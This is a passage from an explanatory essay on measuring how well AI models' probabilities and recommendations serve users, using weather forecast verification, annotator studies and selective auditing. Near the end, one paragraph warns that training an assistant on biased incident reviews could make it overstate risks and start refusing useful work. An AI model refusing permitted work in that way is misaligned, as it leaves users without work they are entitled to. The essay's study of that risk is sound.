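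LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), compared the two approaches in a computer game. Students managed a company that kept a town's roads free of ice for 120 virtual nights. Salting cost $1,000, and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $6,000, so salting made financial sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Everyone saw a temperature forecast. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days in 100, and others also saw a recommendation based on the 17% threshold. Students could win a few dollars by doing well.

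The table covers the 150 students who began with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts. The last two columns give the share of wrong decisions on nights when the probability was close to 17%:

| Information besides the temperature | Extra expense per night over the best strategy | Salted at 10–16% | Didn't salt at 17–23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| Days in 100 | $205 | 21% | 54% |
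| Recommendation | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| None | $330 | 30% | 51% |

Both forms of probability significantly reduced the expense, but the recommendation did not. Anyone who followed it every night would have had no extra expense, but students followed it for an average of only three nights before first ignoring it.

The students did not use the probabilities especially well. Just above the threshold, those who saw percentages wrongly skipped salting more often than those who saw only the temperature. When asked about their strategy, only two of the 155 students with probabilities said they compared the cost of salting with the penalty. The students who named a percentage at which they salted put it at 31% on average, nearly twice the correct figure.

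In a second experiment with 164 students, LeClerc explained how the recommendations worked or why following them would pay in the long run. Neither explanation significantly reduced the expense. This time, recommendations without an explanation cut the share of wrong decisions near the threshold from 41% to 35%. In a third experiment, with 170 students, the recommendation came with a probability. This lowered the expense from $1,121 a night to $1,034 when the probability was given as a percentage and to $1,054 when it was given as days in 100. LeClerc concluded that the combination works best, but this experiment had no group that saw only probabilities, so it can't show what the recommendation added.

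Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, did include such a group. They had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which paying a fixed cost prevented a possible loss of 100 tokens. The students knew the loss would occur in half of the rounds on average. The cost was 25 tokens for some students, whose best default was to pay, and 75 for others, whose best default was to take the risk. In each round, students saw the probability of a loss, a recommendation, both or neither.

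Recommendations were better at keeping people to the default when it was the right choice, while probabilities were better at getting them to depart from it. Showing both gave most of the benefit of each. As in LeClerc's study, explaining how the recommendations worked was not a good substitute for giving the probability.

LeClerc's results near the threshold fit this pattern. The average chance of freezing was above 17%, so salting was the best default. Students given recommendations were better at salting when they should, while those given percentages were better at not salting when it wasn't warranted.

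Most of this evidence comes from students, who may not be typical. In a survey of 462 people that included a salting task, *Understanding clinical and non-clinical decisions under uncertainty* found that medical students and doctors made better decisions than people without medical training. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, still concludes that numerical probabilities help a broad range of people, including those without higher education, as long as the presentation suits the decision they have to make.

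A calendar assistant could likewise show "70% likely that you want this meeting" beside its recommendation. The user whose threshold is 0.85 could then turn down a recommendation made for someone with a lower threshold. Showing the probability would also help users notice when it doesn't match the recommendation, which Sun and colleagues found can happen.

### False alarms and later compliance

People may stop heeding warnings after too many false alarms (the cry wolf effect). One proposed remedy is to warn only at higher probabilities. LeClerc and Joslyn tested this with the salting game in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015). LeClerc's dissertation gives results for 354 students over 60 nights. The penalty was now $5,000, so the right threshold was 20%, but different groups received recommendations based on thresholds from 10% to 40%. Some also saw the probability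 of freezing.

LeClerc measured compliance against what people did without advice. A score of 1.10 means that students' choices agreed with the recommendations 10% more often than those of students who never saw them:

| Recommends salting from | False alarm ratio | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, with probability | Expense per night, advice only | Expense per night, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
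| 10% | 68% | 1.05 | 1.06 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 1.11 | 1.20 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 1.10 | 1.23 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 0.99 | 1.00 | $1,042 | $997 |

Adding the probability to the advice at the 20% threshold improved both compliance and decisions. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on students who saw only the advice, but it lowered the false alarm ratio by only four percentage points, so this result is weak evidence that false alarms don't matter. Raising the threshold also increased misses, and at 40% the recommendations missed 11 of the 18 freezes. Students reported more trust in the forecasts at 40% than at 20% but followed the advice less, so asking users whether they trust an assistant is a poor substitute for observing what they do.

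How good the advice looks depends on the baseline. Students without advice spent an average of $1,084 a night, and the best strategy would have cost $920. With the 20% threshold, advice alone saved 21% of the difference, and advice with a probability saved 57%. But salting every night would have cost only $1,000, less than students spent with advice alone. The students' own judgment was an easier baseline to beat than the base rate, partly because they didn't know the base rate and partly because LeClerc excluded anyone who salted every night.

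Other evidence on false alarms is mixed. Bolton and Katok found a cry wolf effect that was stronger for recommendations than for probabilities. They suggest that a plain recommendation sounds more certain than it is, so a false alarm damages its credibility more. LeClerc cites field research in which earlier false alarms contributed to people's decisions to ignore hurricane evacuation orders, but also an analysis that found most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again.

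Field studies of compliance also need a baseline. In one study LeClerc cites, people inside the area of a tornado warning were no more likely to seek shelter than people outside it. Some people inside did take shelter, but the warning may not have been the reason.

Poor early forecasts may reduce people's trust in better ones that follow. In LeClerc's first experiment, students who saw the less accurate forecasts first rated their trust in the more accurate ones at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for students who saw the more accurate ones first. The first group also made worse decisions with the more accurate forecasts, and probabilities no longer gave them a significant advantage. Fatigue may explain part of the difference, because these students reached the more accurate forecasts later in the game. An assistant that makes many poor recommendations in its first weeks could have the same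 problem, even if its developers recalibrate it afterward.

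## Establishing what the user wanted

All the scores for assistants A and B assume that someone later found out, without error, what the user wanted in each of the 1,000 messages. With a real assistant, the evidence of what the user wanted can be as unreliable as the assistant's own judgment.

Weather observations contain errors too. Wind can keep some of the rain out of a gauge, and the gauge measures rain at only one spot. CAWCR lists errors in measurement, sampling and later data processing. Meteorologists mostly ignore these errors, which works as long as they are much smaller than the forecast errors.

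If an evaluator of the calendar assistants recorded the wrong answer for a random 10% of messages, B's group at 0.95 would seem to contain 86% wanted meetings, and its group at 0.2 would seem to contain 26%. B's reliability term would rise from 0 to 0.0042, not far below A's 0.0061, even though B is perfectly calibrated. A would still have the better Brier score, 0.176 against B's 0.186. CAWCR similarly notes that flawed observations can often show which of two forecasts is better. But the comparison holds here only because the errors are unrelated to the forecasts. An evaluator who tends to make the same mistakes as A will make A look better than it is.

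### Asking users and watching what they do

The user's own answer is the most direct evidence of what they wanted, but people can answer out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming assistant approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate is expected. Anthropic also suspects that many users approve requests without reading them, and such approvals are weak evidence of what they want.

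People may also misunderstand the question. *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* (2012) asked people to classify the purpose of a search they had just made. The results were unsatisfactory despite detailed instructions, apparently because people did not understand the task. A question like "Do you want this meeting on your calendar?" is easier to understand.

An evaluator can instead watch for later corrections, such as deleted calendar entries, but many mistakes are never corrected. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The share was still 50% among those where the user had sent more than one message. Some people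 don't know that they can object. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), inexperienced users often gave up, and one of them explained that ChatGPT "never asked me to" give feedback.

Missing corrections can make an assistant look calibrated when it isn't. Suppose A creates entries for its 100 messages at 0.9, and the user doesn't want 20 of them but deletes only 10. The log then shows 90 kept entries, which matches A's stated 90%, although the user wanted only 80. A user may also delete a meeting they wanted because the other person canceled, and the log would then wrongly count that entry as unwanted.

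### Annotators and model judges

Researchers often ask other people to judge what a user wanted, and check these labels by measuring how well the annotators agree, usually with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. CAWCR lists it among the forecast scores as the Heidke skill score. In *Actionable Email Intent Modeling with Reparametrized RNNs* (2017), two annotators read 399 emails, imagined being the recipient and chose the action they would most likely take. Their kappa was 0.75. In *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation* (2025), annotators judged whether an assistant operating a phone needed to consult the user at each step, and their kappa was 0.64.

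These figures show that annotators agree with each other, which doesn't make them right about the user. Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues, in *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments*, tested the difference. Eleven scientists and PhD students labeled 605 of their own Google searches, and outside assessors labeled the same searches. These are the kappas for four of the seven labels:

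| Label | Between assessors | Between assessor and searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Whether location matters | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Whether time matters | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Purpose (find information, reach a site or do something) | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The assessors agreed with each other much more than with the searchers. One reason is that the searches often contained no clue. Only two of the 90 searches for which time mattered a lot included a word related to time. Assessors who read the same few words are likely to make the same guess, even when it is wrong. The problem also occurs outside search. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels with the emotions that people reported for their own posts, and found kappas between 0 and 0.45 for both human annotators and language models.

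Dropping the cases on which annotators disagree, as *MAILEX* (2023) did for a set of labeled emails, can make the remaining labels look cleaner. It also removes some of the most ambiguous messages, so an assistant will probably score better on what is left than on a real inbox.

Language models are a cheaper substitute for annotators. They can be fairly accurate when a question has a right answer, as with the judge that Zhang and colleagues used to mark their agents' answers. They are less dependable at judging what matters to a particular person. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people rated about 20% of a user's known attributes as relevant to a new request, while model judges rated 40–60% as relevant. An assistant calibrated against those models would use personal details far too often by human standards. The choice of judge can also change the result. In *From Preference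 Data to Personalization* (2026), one model classified 42.1% of responses as agreeing with the user inappropriately, and another classified 30.6% that way.

Models also tend to agree with each other, which can be mistaken for accuracy. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) used language models to label the intent of 60 messages, 17 of them deliberately hard. Other models agreed with these labels at a kappa of 0.68 to 0.71, but two human annotators agreed with them only at 0.44 and 0.48, about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. When two models labeled Potts and Sudhof's conversations from the transcripts, their kappa was 0.62. It rose to 0.84 when both worked only from the same short report on each conversation, but this doesn't show that the labels became more accurate.

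Choosing the judge that agrees best with annotators can therefore mean choosing a worse judge. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), two people rated an agent's work as outside observers. They agreed more with a model that also judged as an outside observer than with a model playing the user. But only the model playing the user knew everything the user needed, and its ratings better separated successful work from failures.

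### Simulated users

When a language model plays the user, as in the tests of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' REVOIR, the researchers know the user's goal because they specify it, but the model may not behave like a person.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 customer service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers tend to be polite and to give all the details at once, which makes the agent's job easier. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Telling a simulator to act more like a person made some of its habits more realistic but made it less like a person overall.

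The people's judgments of success also differed from the automatic scores. People considered 71% of the attempts that failed automatic scoring successful, and a third of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither standard is reliable here, because some of the benchmark's answers are known to be wrong and a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order.

Results also depend on which model plays the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the simulator moved an agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. They then had people play the user in 18 of the tasks. With Americans, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on the hardest tasks, which it had never completed with a simulated user, and 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Part of both gaps could be due to chance, because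 each simulated rate is based on only five runs. The average gap was 20 percentage points for speakers of African American English and 12 for speakers of Standard American English, so a simulator can be less accurate for some users than for others.

### Messages the assistant never acts on

Even perfect feedback can be one-sided. If A creates entries only for the 100 messages it rates 0.9, the feedback shows that the user wanted 80 of those meetings, but it doesn't cover the 170 wanted meetings in the other 900 messages. The log shows a success rate of 80%, but A entered only 80 of the 250 wanted meetings, a hit rate of 32%.

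*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) calls this the problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Medical researchers have long called a version of it verification bias. If only patients with a suspicious scan get a biopsy, nobody finds out how many cancers the scan missed.

The remedy is to check some of the other messages at random. Suppose an evaluator asks the user about 90 of the 900, or 10%. About 17 should turn out to contain wanted meetings. Each checked message represents ten, so the estimate is 170 missed meetings. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

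900 × √(0.19 × 0.81 × 0.9 / 90) ≈ 35.

The 0.9 accounts for the tenth of the messages whose answers the evaluator already knows. The true number of missed meetings is probably between 100 and 240, and the hit rate between 25% and 44%. These ranges are wide, but the evaluator could not estimate either number from the log alone.

The evaluator can do slightly better by checking a larger share of the messages where misses are more common. With 36 checks at a stated probability of 0.1, 24 at 0.3, and 15 each at 0.5 and 0.7, the standard error falls to about 30. The evaluator must then weight each result by the number of messages it represents. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle to monitor AI decisions as they arrive. Its method sends every low-confidence decision to a human expert and spot-checks the rest with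 a small fixed probability, so that an error found by a 10% spot check counts ten times.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to check only the cases labeled positive. A small language model labeled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. It mislabeled fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs, so someone who checked only the postings labeled remote would have been satisfied. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs. The missed jobs paid about 8% more than similar remote jobs it caught, because the model tended to overlook a single mention of remote work in a long posting, and long postings are for better-paid jobs. An assistant's misses may be unusual in the same way. If A mostly overlooks meetings proposed deep inside long emails from clients, counting its misses will understate the harm.

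The checks also take up the user's time. At 1 minute each, 90 questions take 90 minutes. The user who loses 15 minutes to a missed meeting still saves time overall, since the 17 meetings the questions uncover save 255 minutes (assuming the answers come in time). The cautious user loses only 3 minutes to a missed meeting, so the questions save 51 minutes, which is 39 fewer than they take.

Interruptions may do harm beyond the time they take. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted a mode that doesn't ask for permission completed about 25% more code changes, though the people who chose it may have been more productive anyway. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), students who found unrequested help from an AI tutor annoying were less willing to accept it. An evaluator who questions users too often may therefore make them less receptive to the assistant.

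### Suggestions that create the intent they predict

An assistant's suggestion can change what a person wants, whereas a rain forecast doesn't affect the rain. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) studied writers who received a total of 1,100 unrequested suggestions from AI partners. The writers said some of these gave them ideas or directions they had not reached on their own. If a writer follows such a suggestion, the assistant seems to have predicted an intention that didn't exist before the suggestion.

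Whether people accept a suggestion also depends on when they see it. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a two-week study of 18 users, who accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate. An acceptance rate therefore partly measures an assistant's timing.

Withholding some suggestions at random would show how much suggestions change what users do. The same experiment also measures the value of advice. Suppose an assistant estimates a 0.7 probability that the user wants to schedule a meeting for each of 200 messages, and shows its suggestion for a random half of them. The user schedules 70 meetings from the 100 messages with a suggestion and 50 from the 100 without. An evaluator who saw only the first group would call the assistant perfectly calibrated. Comparing the two groups shows that about 20 of the 70 meetings happened because of the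 suggestion, with a standard error of about 7.

The experiment doesn't show whether those 20 meetings were good for the user. The user may have wanted some of them but would have forgotten them, and the assistant may have talked the user into others. Asking about a withheld suggestion beforehand would amount to making it, so the evaluator has to ask after the date has passed, about both the meetings the assistant suggested and the ones it withheld. Even then, people may defend a meeting just because they attended it.

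The nearest case in weather is a warning that changes which tornadoes get reported. A tornado enters the record only if someone notices it or its damage, as in Finley's time. A warning may lead more people to watch for tornadoes, so they may report a weak one that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The warning then looks more accurate than it was, although it had no effect on the tornado.

### Judging only the cases that ended badly

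In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. Six scientists and an official were convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn the public, and the scientists were acquitted in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate that if people evaluate forecasts only after a disaster, the best strategy is always to predict disaster.

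They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes and three forecasters. The first makes the best possible use of the available information, the second always predicts the long-run average, and the third adds a large constant to the first one's forecasts. The table gives their mean squared errors:

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
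| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Always far too high | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The third forecaster is by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. This depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the available information almost completely determines them, the best forecaster overall is also the best on the extreme cases.

The same thing happens if an evaluator of the calendar assistants reviews only the 250 messages in which the user wanted a meeting. A's mean squared error on these is 0.24 and B's is 0.45. An assistant that gave every message a probability of 0.9 would get 0.01 on them, although its Brier score on all 1,000 messages would be 0.61.

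Reviewers of AI incidents can make this mistake. Suppose an assistant estimates a 1% risk of serious harm for each of 1,000 actions, and ten of them cause serious harm. Reviewers who look only at those ten would find that the assistant called the risk low every time, even though its estimates matched the actual rate of harm. If the developers respond by training it to report higher risks, its estimates will become less accurate and it may start refusing useful work. Reviewers can still find out what went wrong in each case. They may also decide that 1% was too high a risk to accept, but that would be a problem with the threshold for acting rather than with the estimates.

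Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. To judge the 1% estimates, an evaluator needs a sample drawn from all the actions that received them, including the uneventful ones. The other remedy is a score that gives more weight to the thresholds that matter for extreme events, but no extra weight to the cases in which those events occurred. In the simulation, such scores again ranked the best possible forecaster first.

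### How many cases, and for how long

The precision of a value estimate depends mainly on the number of events. Finley made 2,803 forecasts, but they covered only 51 tornadoes, so chance could easily have moved his hit rate of 55% by 14 percentage points. For the user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.25, B's relative value of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.03, based on 250 wanted meetings. If the user wanted a meeting in 1% of the messages, only ten meetings would be wanted, and the standard error would be about 0.15 at a ratio of 0.01, where the value would then peak. Reducing it to 0.03 would take 25,000 messages.

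Random checks also become less informative. If 1% of the messages an assistant doesn't act on contain wanted meetings, 90 checks have a 40% chance of finding none. Gibbs and colleagues note that their guarantees may be weak when errors are rare. The guarantees keep the share of errors that escape review within some margin of a chosen target, and that margin is at least 1 divided by the product of the spot-check probability and the expected number of errors. With 1% spot checks and 50 expected errors, the margin is at least 200 percentage points, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any share from 0% to 100%.

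Combining data from many users gives an evaluator more events but can hide differences between users. Collecting more cases from one user takes time, during which the assistant or the user may change. Suppose A handles 1,000 messages a month, the evaluator keeps making 90 random checks, and missed meetings rise from 170 to 200 a month. The increase is smaller than the standard error for one month. Even an evaluator who knew the old figure exactly would need about six months of checks before the difference reached twice its standard error, and the developers may have replaced the model by then.

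A new model can make old failure rates obsolete. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old requests to four newer models and found substantially fewer failures, though users' original messages still gave no sign of most of these failures. An evaluator can test a new assistant on old messages in the same way if there is a record of what the user wanted. The test doesn't show how the user would respond to the new assistant's questions and suggestions, and people may ask for different things than they did two years earlier.

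Some of the old record is still usable. A new model requires new estimates of the hit rate and false alarm rate, but the user's base rate and costs stay the same. If the user changes jobs instead, adjusting for the new base rate and costs may be enough, as with the user who wanted fewer meetings.
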